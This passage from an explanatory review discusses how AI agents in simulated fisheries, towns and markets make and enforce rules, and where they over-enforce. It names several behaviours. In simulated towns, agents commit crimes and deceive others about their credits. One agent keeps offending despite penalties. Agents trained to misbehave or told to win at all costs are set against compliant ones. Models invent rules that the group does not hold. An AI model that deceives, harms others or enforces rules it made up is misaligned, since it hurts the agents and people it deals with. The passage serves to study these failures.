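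Automatic laws can also fail to act when the group needs them. A group running on Mistral Small 4 passed a law to top up the accounts of poor members, but the law didn't take the money out of the treasury. The trial run didn't reveal the mistake because no member was poor at the time. Whenever a member later became poor, the software cancelled the payment because it would have created resources out of nothing.

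Other conditional laws worked as intended. A group running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed a law that cut membership to the number a full lake could feed when the stock fell below 60 per cent of capacity. It removed one agent in the round after the vote, and nobody starved. Across all voting and dictator runs, agents enacted 66 laws that could remove members but had removed nobody in the trial run. In 24 of these cases, a member was later removed, though another law may sometimes have been responsible.

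Testing the Qwen and Mistral laws in several hypothetical scenarios, such as a half-empty lake, would have exposed the faults in both, but such tests can't cover every situation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a proof by Huang and colleagues that when agreements leave some situations uncovered, no set of rules can fully close the gap between what self-interested agents do and what is best for the group.

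Another option is to leave enforcement to the agents' judgement. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents vote on fishing norms stated in ordinary language. Each agent then decides whether someone has broken a norm and whether to use its own resources to punish them. Such an agent can ignore a rule that no longer makes sense, but it can also misread the rule or punish someone wrongly. In *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a model acting as legislature periodically reviews past cases and revises the law, but the agents subject to that law don't vote on it.

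### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares constitutions that agents wrote and voted on with constitutions that an outside program found. The program used a method from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026). A language model proposes changes to a constitution, and the software runs the simulation under each version. The model then proposes further changes to the versions that score best.

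One of the three test environments was a public goods game with six agents. Each agent received 10 tokens a round, and the game multiplied their contributions by 1.5 and split the total equally. An agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another, and every ten rounds the game eliminated the poorest agent. The search produced three rules: contribute all 10 tokens, spend 1 token to punish someone who contributed less, and announce that you intend to contribute. Across all three environments, none of the 30 groups that wrote their own rules adopted this kind of punishment.

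In 29 of the 30 groups that Niranjani and colleagues studied, the agents adopted penalties, such as a 5 per cent deduction for contributing too little, but expected an official to impose them. The simulation had no such official, so the penalties were never imposed. The researchers conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions on their own members. Their breakdown suggests a narrower conclusion, that these agents were willing to have rule-breakers punished but wrote no rule that told them to do it themselves.

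The evolved constitution's higher scores also don't show that punishing works. The researchers repeated the game with different multipliers. When the multiplier is 1, the pool neither creates nor destroys tokens, so only punishment can make the group poorer. A group that never punishes would score 0.75 on the paper's measure of wealth, because agents eliminated early earn nothing afterwards. Groups without a constitution averaged 0.65, groups that wrote their own 0.73, and groups with the evolved one 0.75. The paper lists spending on punishment as zero in every run, but these figures imply that agents without a constitution punished a lot. Agents with the evolved constitution hardly punished, even though it told them to, presumably because nearly everyone followed its first rule and contributed everything. Running the evolved constitution without its punishment rule would show whether the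 threat of punishment helped or the instruction to contribute was enough.

The table shows the overall scores, which in this game depend almost entirely on wealth. The researchers evolved the constitution for a multiplier of 1.5 and used it unchanged for the other rows.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Written by the agents | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
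| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, an agent that keeps its 10 tokens has 10, but if everyone contributes, each gets back only 7.5. The evolved constitution still required agents to contribute everything and to punish anyone who didn't. An agent that kept its tokens would have been protecting the group's wealth, so punishing it would have been over-enforcement. The agents who wrote their own rules knew the multiplier and did better. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting from an evolved constitution and letting the agents amend it as conditions change. That would help only if the agents notice that a rule has stopped working and vote to change it.

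## Sanctions and removals in simulated towns and markets

Agents in the fishery voted down nearly every law that would have exiled a member, so that experiment can't show how penalties affect the agents that receive them. Simulated towns and markets are better for studying this, because agents there can commit offences, report one another and be penalised. Emergence World, a simulation that received wide press coverage, had no working enforcement. A later reconstruction added penalties, but the worst offender kept offending. In a separate study of competing agents, a rule that removed every reported agent often removed innocent ones.

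### A town where reports led nowhere

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving, talking, writing, trading and voting. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned mainly by presenting their achievements and winning one another's votes. They could also punch one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings. The instructions described these acts as criminal but also listed punching as a way to gain influence.

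The researchers set up five versions of the town, one for each of four models and one for a mixture of all four, and ran each several times. The crime counts in the table come from *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, the company behind the study.

| Model running the agents | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 |
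| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 |

These figures come from one representative run per town. The researchers saw the same broad pattern in other runs, but the numbers varied. They used cheaper models rather than each company's best. The count for the mixed town is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by agent gives a different total, 237.

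The models played the residents of the simulated towns, and nobody enforced the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that an agent could file a complaint at the police station, but complaints had no effect. It also concludes from the logs that agents died from lack of energy, not from crime. Grok's town therefore shows how its agents behaved without enforcement, and is not evidence that they would enforce rules harshly or that their crimes killed them. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nonetheless describes the models as governing virtual societies. It also credits Gemini with maintaining order, although Gemini's town had the most crimes. Gizmodo likewise ran a story about models in charge of a society.

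The town's agents could officially punish a member only by voting to penalise or remove it, which required 70 per cent of them to agree. An agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, but Emergence AI links this to a breakdown in governance and relationships, not to any particular crime.

Some agents punished offenders themselves. In the mixed town, an agent running on Gemini twice burned the home of Kade, an agent running on Claude. Kade then threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues call these offences retaliatory and take them as a sign that a model's good behaviour depends on its neighbours, since Kade had committed no crimes in the Claude town. But Kade was also punishing a serious offence that no official would punish. The crime counts combine private punishments like this with unprovoked attacks, so they don't measure how much of the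 violence was an attempt to enforce a rule.

The Claude town is more informative about lawmaking. Its agents cast 98 per cent of their votes for proposals and added 32 articles to the constitution. An early "inaction tax" took credits from stagnant agents. Such a tax could punish agents that harm nobody, although the town's original constitution already treated stagnation as a breach. Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but did not measure whether agents obeyed them, so the results don't show whether the town over-enforced its laws. Despite all the lawmaking, credit records show 18 occasions when an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

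### An offender that kept offending

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town to find out what happens when offences have consequences. Since the original software isn't public, they worked from its published prompts, agent profiles and logs. All ten agents ran on a newer Grok model, and each took one turn per simulated hour. The researchers added intimidation as a fourth crime and made crime more rewarding. A punch or a threat raised an agent's Influence by 80 points, and agents with more Influence earned more for their work.

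A victim or witness could report a crime, and the software penalised the offender as soon as it counted the report as proven. The researchers compared two standards of proof:

- With uncertain proof, the software decided by chance whether to uphold a report of a real crime. It used the rates at which police in New South Wales take legal action, from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation.
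- With certain proof, every action left a signed entry in a shared record, and the software upheld any report that matched a crime in the record.

At first, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few went there. In a follow-up, they could report from anywhere. The agents committed 272 crimes and received 57 penalties over ten runs of two simulated days each. The software upheld 42 per cent of reports under uncertain proof and 92 per cent under certain proof.

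One agent, Anchor, committed 233 of the crimes and received 54 of the penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. Agents committed another crime after all but eight of the penalties, and seven of those eight came in the last two hours of a run, when little time was left to offend.

Anchor's profile, which the researchers took from Emergence World, told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as a penalty. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that a penalty may not change an agent's behaviour if the agent's instructions stay the same.

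The short gap between crimes is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Anchor averaged roughly one crime every two hours, so its next crime was likely to come soon whether or not it had just been penalized. Comparing the gaps after punished and unpunished crimes would show whether penalties slowed it down.

Crime also still paid. In the researchers' rough calculation, a threat gained the offender 80 points and a proven report cost it 210. A selfish agent would therefore stop only if the chance of a penalty was high enough:

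*chance of a penalty needed to deter = gain from the crime ÷ cost of the penalty = 80 ÷ 210 ≈ 38%*

Only 14 per cent of crimes led to a penalty under uncertain proof and 31 per cent under certain proof, so even an agent that cared only about its points would have had reason to continue. Anchor may not have cared about its points, though, because switching off the effects of Influence in the earlier experiment did not clearly reduce crime. An experiment with larger or more frequent penalties could distinguish between the two explanations.

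Reporting an offender did not protect an agent from it. In the follow-up, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe these crimes as retribution. Some probably were, but Anchor attacked so often that it would have hit some of its accusers anyway.

These results come from one model family and depend heavily on one agent that was instructed to cause trouble. In Emergence World, an agent with the same profile committed no crimes when it ran on Claude, although crime also brought smaller rewards there. The researchers also have a commercial interest in finding that penalties fail, because they designed the technology behind the shared record, which can also block forbidden actions in advance. But they registered their plans beforehand and published all their runs, which makes selective reporting less likely. They had only five runs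 per condition, with large differences between runs, and did not test for statistical significance.

### Deterring others or stopping the offender

A penalty that doesn't change its target's behavior can still be useful if it deters other agents, so the table lists Anchor's crimes separately from those of the other nine agents. Each row covers five runs, which lasted three days when agents had to report at the police station and two days when they could report from anywhere.

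| Where agents could report | Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station | None | 152 | 39 | 0 |
| Police station | Uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 17 |
| Police station | Certain proof | 251 | 9 | 11 |
| Anywhere | Uncertain proof | 126 | 28 | 21 |
| Anywhere | Certain proof | 107 | 11 | 36 |

The other nine agents committed fewer crimes with enforcement than without it, and fewer still when proof was certain. Each prompt described how enforcement worked and, when proof was certain, included the statement that a reported crime "is always proven". In the follow-up, only three of the 57 penalties went to agents other than Anchor. The description alone, rather than the penalties, might have been enough to deter the others, at least for two or three days. If so, repeatedly punishing Anchor did little beyond keeping that description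 accurate.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues say that the drop in crime under certain proof in the follow-up came from the other nine agents. Those agents' crimes fell much more in percentage terms, but their combined total fell by only 17, while Anchor's fell by 19. Given how much the runs varied, Anchor's drop could easily be chance. The apparent rise in Anchor's crimes when the researchers first introduced enforcement could also be chance, because the effect of enforcement on individual runs was erratic. With certain proof, one run had 2 crimes and another had 123.

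Deterrence could not have solved most of this town's problem. Anchor committed 233 of the 272 crimes in the follow-up, and stopping it required incapacitation, which means taking away an offender's ability to repeat the offence. Prison does this to people, and exile would have done it in the fishery. A simulation can do it more gently by disabling the tools an agent used to commit its crimes while leaving it free to work, talk and vote.

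In one version of the first experiment, the software refused every agent's attempts to commit crimes, which guaranteed that none occurred. Such a block works whether or not the agent understands it, remembers it or minds it. Anchor made 36 of the 37 refused attempts, so blocking Anchor alone, which the researchers did not try, would probably have achieved nearly the same result.

Deterrence and incapacitation require different evidence. An enforcer needs reason to think that other agents know about the penalty and would otherwise offend if it is punishing to deter, and that this particular agent did it and would do it again if it is punishing to incapacitate. Fifty-four penalties in ten short runs were plenty of evidence that Anchor would reoffend, and an enforcer that kept issuing the same penalty was ignoring that evidence. By Bentham's standard, the later penalties were inefficacious unless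 they influenced someone else. The enforcement was both too harsh, because it imposed penalties with no clear benefit, and too lenient, because it let the attacks continue.

A penalty can also repair harm without changing anyone's behaviour. *Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) tested this in a simulated fishery where a single greedy outsider could empty the lake within two or three rounds. Social pressure did not stop the collapse. When a majority vote could return an offender's catch to the lake, cooperation improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Returning the fish helps the group even if the offender tries to take them again next round. This remedy suits theft and overfishing better than threats or punches because what was taken can be returned.

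### Removing agents on the strength of a report

Incapacitating the wrong agent can do lasting damage, especially when the penalty is permanent removal. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, measured how often this happens under different rules. They used three settings:

- **Advertising.** Agents promote products on social media and compete for the votes of simulated users. They must follow standards adapted from Meta's advertising policies, such as a ban on deceptive claims.
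- **Chatbots.** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. The agents must follow rules adapted from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishery.** Agents share a lake and must fish sustainably and report honestly on their fishing.

Half of the agents were meant to comply with the rules, and the researchers had trained or prompted the other half to misbehave. Agents could report one another for violations, and some of these reports were false. A removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

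The simplest rule removed every reported agent at once. When the researchers had trained the misbehaving agents on bad advice and insecure code, this rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators in the advertising and chatbot settings, but it worked better in the fishery. When the researchers instead told the misbehaving agents to win at all costs, the fishery lost most of its agents within three rounds.

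A second rule had a small language model examine the reported agent's recent actions and remove the agent only if it found a clear violation. The most reliable rule also kept track of how often each reporter had been right:

*reliability = (2 + confirmed reports) ÷ (3 + confirmed reports + deductions for rejected reports)*

The deduction is 3 for the first rejected report, 6 for the second and 9 for the third. Every agent starts with a reliability of two thirds. When several reports concern the same agent, the program adds up the reporters' reliability and checks the accusation only once the total reaches two thirds. The table shows how quickly an agent with no confirmed reports loses influence, and how many confirmed reports it would need to return to its starting level.

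| Rejected reports | Reliability | Confirmed reports needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 36 |

One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check. After one rejected report, the agent needs support from a second report of equal weight. This protects innocent agents, but it can delay action when an honest agent that has made mistakes sees a real violation.

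The escalating penalties apply only to the credibility of agents that make bad accusations. An agent that breaks one of the setting's rules still loses its place the first time the checking model confirms a clear violation.

### Wrongful and correct removals

To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt tracked two rates over the 15 rounds:

*wrongful removal rate = compliant agents removed ÷ all compliant agents*

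*correct removal rate = violators removed ÷ all violators*

A rule that picked agents at random would raise both rates equally. The researchers' best rule removed the same share of violators as the simplest rule but half as many compliant agents. They also combined the two rates into a score that measures how much correct removals exceed wrongful ones. A score of 1 is no better than random, and higher is better. The table shows the scores for two of the four kinds of misbehaving agents.

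| Setting | Misbehaving agents | Remove every reported agent | Check each report | Track reliability and escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Trained on bad data | 1.33 | 1.89 | 2.76 |
| Advertising | Told to win at all costs | 1.97 | 3.38 | 3.25 |
| Chatbots | Trained on bad data | 1.10 | 1.89 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots | Told to win at all costs | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.93 |
| Fishery | Trained on bad data | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.47 |
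| Fishery | Told to win at all costs | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.91 |

Tracking reliability with escalation beat removing every reported agent in all 12 combinations of setting and misbehaving agents. That comparison favors tracking, because removing every reported agent involves no checking. Compared with a rule that checks every report, tracking did better in ten of the 12 combinations but clearly worse in one, the chatbot setting with agents told to win at all costs. Much of the improvement therefore comes from checking the evidence before acting on it.

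Another rule removed the reporter whenever the checker rejected a report. It had the highest score in five combinations, but in the chatbot setting with trained agents it scored 0.72, worse than random. Compliant agents sometimes made honest mistakes, and this rule punished one mistake as severely as a long record of false accusations.

A cautious rule can score well by removing few agents and choosing them accurately, while most of the harm continues. Ye and Steinhardt found that the escalating rule removed violators more slowly in some settings, so some of its protection for innocent agents came with under-enforcement. How much the delay matters depends on the damage a violator can do in the meantime. An overfished lake may not recover, but a platform can still delete a misleading advertisement a few rounds late.

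Both rates rely on a language model's labels of who had broken the rules. The model missed some violations that a stronger model caught, so a few of the wrongful removals may have been correct. The labels also put removal rules that act early at a disadvantage, because an agent counted as compliant unless it committed a violation during the run, and an agent removed in the second round had little time to commit one.

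For over-enforcement, the more important problem is that the rate of wrongful removals measures mistakes about guilt but not penalties that are too heavy for the offence. An agent counted as a violator after a single violation in 15 rounds, and permanently removing it then counted as correct. An advertising agent that posted one exaggerated claim could therefore be removed for good without raising the rate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could suspend agents temporarily or reduce how often they can act. These penalties would do less damage when a report was wrong, but they would also give agents less reason to obey.

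## Enforcing rules that have no direct use

A rule against deceptive advertising protects consumers, even if permanent removal is too harsh a penalty for a first violation. Many dress codes protect nobody, so punishing people who break them looks like over-enforcement. The strongest counterargument is that enforcing a pointless rule can show members whether their group would enforce the rules that matter. Simulations support this argument, but only under narrow conditions. Recent tests suggest that language models often don't meet one of those conditions, because they come to believe their group has rules that it doesn't.

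### Why pointless rules survive

Punishment can keep almost any behaviour going in a group, as Boyd and Richerson showed in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (1992). Their examples include wearing a tie and eating the brains of dead relatives. Punishment can sustain such behaviour if members punish both those who break the rule and those who fail to punish rule-breakers.

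Suppose that each member of a group loses 1 point a day by wearing a tie and 2 points by punishing someone. Anyone who doesn't wear a tie loses 5 points, and so does anyone who fails to punish a person without one. Everyone therefore wears a tie, losing 1 point instead of 5, and is willing to punish, losing 2 instead of 5, although nobody benefits from the ties. The calculation would be the same if the rule required something useful.

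Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that punishment stays fairly rare without the penalty for failing to punish, because members can leave it to others. The lax farms in Chassang's economy do the same.

A group's enforcement of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is useful. An AI enforcer that learns rules by watching people could pick up useless ones too, and keep enforcing them after people have stopped caring about them. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that machines trained on old texts, such as children's stories from twenty years ago, may perpetuate norms that people have since dropped.

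### What a silly rule can tell members

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if obeying it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. Their example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers on their arrows and keep the arrows warm in smoke, though neither practice seems to help with hunting. The others mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows unusually long. Such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them, and the researchers argue that the rules can also be useful to the group.

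In one model, each interaction involves an outsider who might break a rule and two group members, one a potential victim and the other a bystander. Some members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. Punishers signal in each interaction that they will punish, which slightly lowers their score. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 point if the outsider obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim's score doesn't change either way.

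Membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers, ignoring the points lost to signalling. Members don't know the true share, so they estimate it from the bystanders they have seen. Anyone who decides the group isn't worthwhile leaves for good and gets 0 points from then on.

Silly rules help because they add chances to observe bystanders without reducing the number of important interactions. If silly rules govern 90 per cent of interactions, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction instead of one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when signals use no resources, a large enough proportion of silly rules makes members almost as well off as if they had known the share of punishers from the start. For example, if 99.99 per cent of interactions are silly, a member that watches 100 interactions can expect only 0.01 of them to be important,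 so it learns who punishes before it risks much.

When signals aren't free, each added interaction costs punishers something:

*signalling cost per important interaction = cost of one signal ÷ (1 − share of silly interactions)*

If 60 per cent of members are punishers, a victim gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average under an important rule. Members are victims half of the time, so their average gain is 0.1 points per important interaction. If 90 per cent of interactions involve silly rules, a punisher who loses 0.02 points per signal loses 0.2 points per important interaction, twice the gain. At 0.0005 points per signal, the total loss is only 0.005. Only punishers lose these points, so when the loss is large, the members who uphold the rules have the most reason to leave.

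### When silly rules saved groups and when they didn't

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. They counted a group as collapsed when fewer than two members remained. The table shows the three situations they compared.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' initial estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
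|---|---|---|---|
| Settled group | 60% | 60%, held firmly | More groups shrink or collapse |
| False alarm | 60% | 60%, held weakly | More groups survive, if signals are cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | 60%, held weakly | Groups collapse sooner, if signals are cheap |

Firm and weak estimates of the share of punishers both started at 60 per cent, but a firm one was equivalent to having already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and a weak one to having seen 1.2 and 0.8. Meeting one non-punisher lowered the firm estimate only to 59 per cent but the weak one to 40 per cent, which was low enough to make membership seem not worthwhile. In groups with many silly rules, members whose estimates had fallen too low quickly saw enough bystanders to correct them. About 75 per cent of the groups in which 90 per cent of interactions were silly lasted for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average.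 Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived.

The faster collapse in the third situation counts as a success in this model because members of a group with too few punishers lose points by staying. It would not be a success for a group that could recover if its members stayed and repaired its enforcement.

In the settled group, silly rules only did damage, because members already knew what they could have learned from the rules. The simulations therefore support the claim that silly rules can reduce uncertainty, but not that every group needs them.

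Two of the model's assumptions make the rules look better than they might be in practice. First, every punisher enforces silly and important rules alike, so enforcing one kind perfectly predicts enforcing the other. A real doorman might be strict about hats and ignore a fight. Second, the model leaves out the people burdened by a rule. In the model, the outsiders aren't members of the group and lose nothing by obeying, and nobody suffers a punishment. A ban on guide dogs could be just as informative as a dress code, but it would keep blind people out of the restaurant.

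### Practice at punishing

A second argument for silly rules is that they help a group learn to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their agents were small neural networks, not language models, and learned by trial and error. They began by acting at random, saw only coloured pixels, and had no concept of a rule or a punishment.

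Eight agents at a time gathered berries, each worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard to work out which berry had caused the loss. Agents could fire a beam at one another. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the others saw that agent change colour, and the first to hit it with the beam earned a reward.

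| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that broke a taboo | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Agent that broke no taboo | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Köster and colleagues compared populations with no taboos, populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and populations with a second taboo on a harmless berry as well. Agents without taboos never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with one taboo did, because the punishment came soon after the mistake. Agents with both taboos learned faster, and for a while their groups earned the most in total, even after losses from the extra punishment. This advantage was clearest in the fourth and fifth of ten training periods.

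The explanation is that agents use the same skill to chase and hit an offender whichever berry it ate, but must learn to avoid each kind of berry separately. The harmless taboo led to more violations early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing, and their better punishment then taught everyone to avoid the poisonous berry. Köster and colleagues also put individual agents in an empty room with a single berry or a single offender. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to punish the offender and better at avoiding the poisonous berry, which supports this explanation.

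The useless taboo also seems to have made punishment more accurate. According to an earlier account of the experiment, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some populations with only the useful taboo went back to punishing innocent agents, while those with both taboos did not. But the useless taboo raised the group's total earnings only in the middle of training. The researchers suggest this may be because upholding it continued to reduce earnings. A group that had learned to punish accurately might therefore do better without it.

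This benefit is unlikely to carry over to language models. They don't need to practise punishing, since most of the models in the bystander games punished readily from the start. An operator can also tell a language model which berry is poisonous. The small agents earned 15 points for each correct punishment, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would enforce a silly rule when doing so left them worse off. The researchers also built the taboos and the colour change into the world, so agents never had to work out what the rules were.

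### Rules that only the newcomer believes in

Language models have difficulty with that last task. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a model in a simulated café with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. The model had errands to run among other agents, and a red X appeared on anyone who broke the rule. After 200 steps, the model began a series of new errands, some in other buildings, with its latest written description of the rule as a guide.

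Across 50 such rules, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished its errands without a violation in 55.3 per cent of tests in the familiar café. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0 per cent, but in 90.7 per cent when the researchers told it the rule. Most of its failures therefore occurred because it had not been told the rule.

The models learned mainly from their own penalties and very little from seeing others act without being penalized. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other social groups. It saw 173 moves break this imaginary rule without a penalty, but dropped the belief only after it received a penalty itself. People in the same experiment said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence. People can also learn how to punish by watching others, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations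 through social observation* (2026).

Li and colleagues then split each model's final beliefs into separate rules. For Claude Opus 5, 43 per cent of these rules were spurious, meaning that the real rule neither stated nor implied them. Another 29 per cent only repeated the instructions for the errand. In one case, Claude correctly described how to queue, but added an exit route and several areas to avoid, none of which the group cared about.

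The 43 per cent is a share of written rules, not of cases or decisions. Claude often listed four or more rules for a café that had only one, so some were bound to be wrong or irrelevant. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the rules, and the study's human check covered a different set of ratings. The extra caution may have been sensible. A violation lost the newcomer 20 points and an extra step only 0.1, so a ten-step detour was worthwhile whenever it avoided more than a 5 per cent risk of a penalty. The newcomer never punished anyone, but if an enforcer held the same beliefs, other agents would bear the consequences of its caution.

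*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in conversation. A newcomer running on a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, discussed hard exam questions with two other agents. Those two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and otherwise answered "No response." A memory of earlier discussions wasn't enough for the newcomer to learn the rules, so the researchers added a second model that studied the group and edited the newcomer's messages.

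This helped, but the editing models also copied habits that nobody enforced. In one group, the only rule was to include a certain symbol. The model also treated a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required, though these were quirks of individual members. The better a model followed the real rule, the more quirks it tended to copy. Comparing accepted messages with rejected ones reduced this copying but didn't eliminate it.

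Copying everything is a reasonable way to get accepted when it has no downside. Wynn and colleagues therefore capped messages at 200 words and gave members quirks that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before each answer. Children copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside, but the models mostly did not adapt. With Gemma 4 31B as the editor, both the newcomer's accuracy and its rule-following fell by more than half. The cap itself may have caused part of the drop, since hard questions need longer answers.

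Gillian Hadfield is an author of all these studies of silly rules and of both tests on language models, so the evidence comes largely from one research programme and needs independent replication.

### When the argument works

An enforcer that acts on a rule nobody else holds gets none of the benefits of silly rules. Its punishments do show that it is willing to punish, but onlookers who don't know the supposed rule just see an attack on someone who did nothing wrong. Members need to know that it will punish violations and leave everyone else alone. The reason to obey depends on both:

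*incentive to obey = penalty × (chance of a penalty after breaking the rule − chance after obeying it)*

If violators have an 80 per cent chance of a 10-point penalty and innocent agents are never punished, the incentive to obey is 8 points. It falls to 5 if the enforcer's imaginary rules give innocent agents a 30 per cent chance of the same penalty. In the berry game, punishment also directly reduced the group's score, by 20 points when the agent hit had eaten the harmless taboo berry and by 55 when it had broken no taboo.

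The argument for enforcing a useless rule therefore works only if the rule puts little burden on anyone, including the people who have to obey it. Members must also share the rule and be able to see whether others enforce it, and enforcement must give them new information about how the group would treat serious violations. A well-known dress code in a new club might meet these conditions if the staff who enforce it also deal with fights. Turning away guide dogs fails the first condition because of the burden on blind customers.

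AI agents may often have easier ways to get the same information. Chassang's farms could read a summary of their partners' rules before trading, and a public record of past penalties would show how reliably an enforcer punishes violations. In a group that already has such information, silly rules would only be a burden, as they were in the settled groups.

Mixed groups of people and AI agents are harder to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask whether large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules would leave people with fewer chances to see whether their group still enforces any rules. They leave that question open, but give clearer advice for when obeying every rule would have serious drawbacks. An AI system should then compromise on the silly rules first, but one that treats all enforced rules as equally important will compromise on all of them equally.

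## How to test whether an AI enforcer follows a rule's purpose

Existing experiments each lack something that a test of over-enforcement needs. Nunes and colleagues stated every rule's purpose, but their models only gave verdicts. The bystanders in *Outraged AI* gave up points to punish, but their game had no rule with a stated purpose. A researcher could combine such designs, first testing single decisions, which are easy to control, and then an ongoing society in which the reason for a rule can disappear.

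### One rule and four kinds of case

Before running any model, the researcher writes down the rule, its purpose and a group outcome that a program can measure. Suppose five agents share a lake, and none may catch more than 7 fish a round. The rule's purpose is to keep the fish stock from shrinking. The outcome is the number of fish the group catches, minus any that agents give up to punish others or lose when punished. Fixing the purpose in advance stops the researcher from later choosing one that makes the model look good.

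The test shouldn't measure obedience. Gupta and colleagues found that agents set up to be altruistic sometimes fished so little that they starved, and a test that rewarded restraint would have given those agents the highest scores.

The next step is to write a case for each combination of wording and purpose, as in the restaurant with the guide dog:

| What the agent does | Breaks the wording | Harms the purpose |
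|---|---|---|
| Catches 12 fish while fish are scarce | Yes | Yes |
| Catches 10 fish while the lake is full | Yes | No |
| Catches 6 fish with a net that also kills young fish | No | Yes |
| Catches 6 fish with an ordinary net | No | No |

A model may treat fishing rules unusually, so the test needs perhaps 20 different rules. Some should be new, so that the model can't have read about them. Wynn and colleagues assembled 48 norms that were unlikely to appear as social norms in training data. A program could check many of them, such as a minimum length for messages. Those norms were arbitrary, though, and anyone testing whether a model follows a rule's purpose has to invent a reason for each new rule.

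### The same cases in three roles

The model is then given these cases in three roles. As a judge, it decides whether the agent broke the rule. As an enforcer, it chooses whether to give up some of its own fish to fine the agent. As a governor, it reads a record of recent catches and votes to keep, amend or repeal the limit.

A model's answers can differ between the roles of judge and enforcer. The self-governing groups that Niranjani and colleagues studied wrote many penalties, but only for an official to impose. The correct answer can also depend on the role. A judge is right to say that the agent with 10 fish broke the rule, but an enforcer who fines that agent has over-enforced. Comparing a model's answers in the two roles shows whether it can recognise a violation without punishing it.

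The governor's vote needs the tightest control because a ballot contains so much information. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm paired each law that removed an agent, immediately or after a delay, with a version that raised the same agent's catch limit instead. This helps separate dislike of removal from dislike of delayed laws. Rehm also showed some voters the full program code, and they still approved delayed removals far more often than immediate ones. For the catch limit, the researcher could hold the same vote twice, once when the lake is short of fish and once when it is full.

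The enforcer's cases should vary in two more ways:

- **The cost of punishing.** An enforcer that follows the purpose should let even a real offender go when a fine would cost the group more than it saves.
- **Whether the prompt states the purpose.** If stating it reduces fines for harmless catches, the model had probably failed to work out what the rule was for. If the fines continue, the model had the information and fined anyway.

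With three costs, each rule has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 versions for the enforcer. Running each version ten times for twenty rules gives 4,800 decisions.

### Scoring the decisions

In an invented example, an enforcer fines agents at these rates:

| | Harms the purpose | Doesn't harm the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the wording | 96% | 70% |
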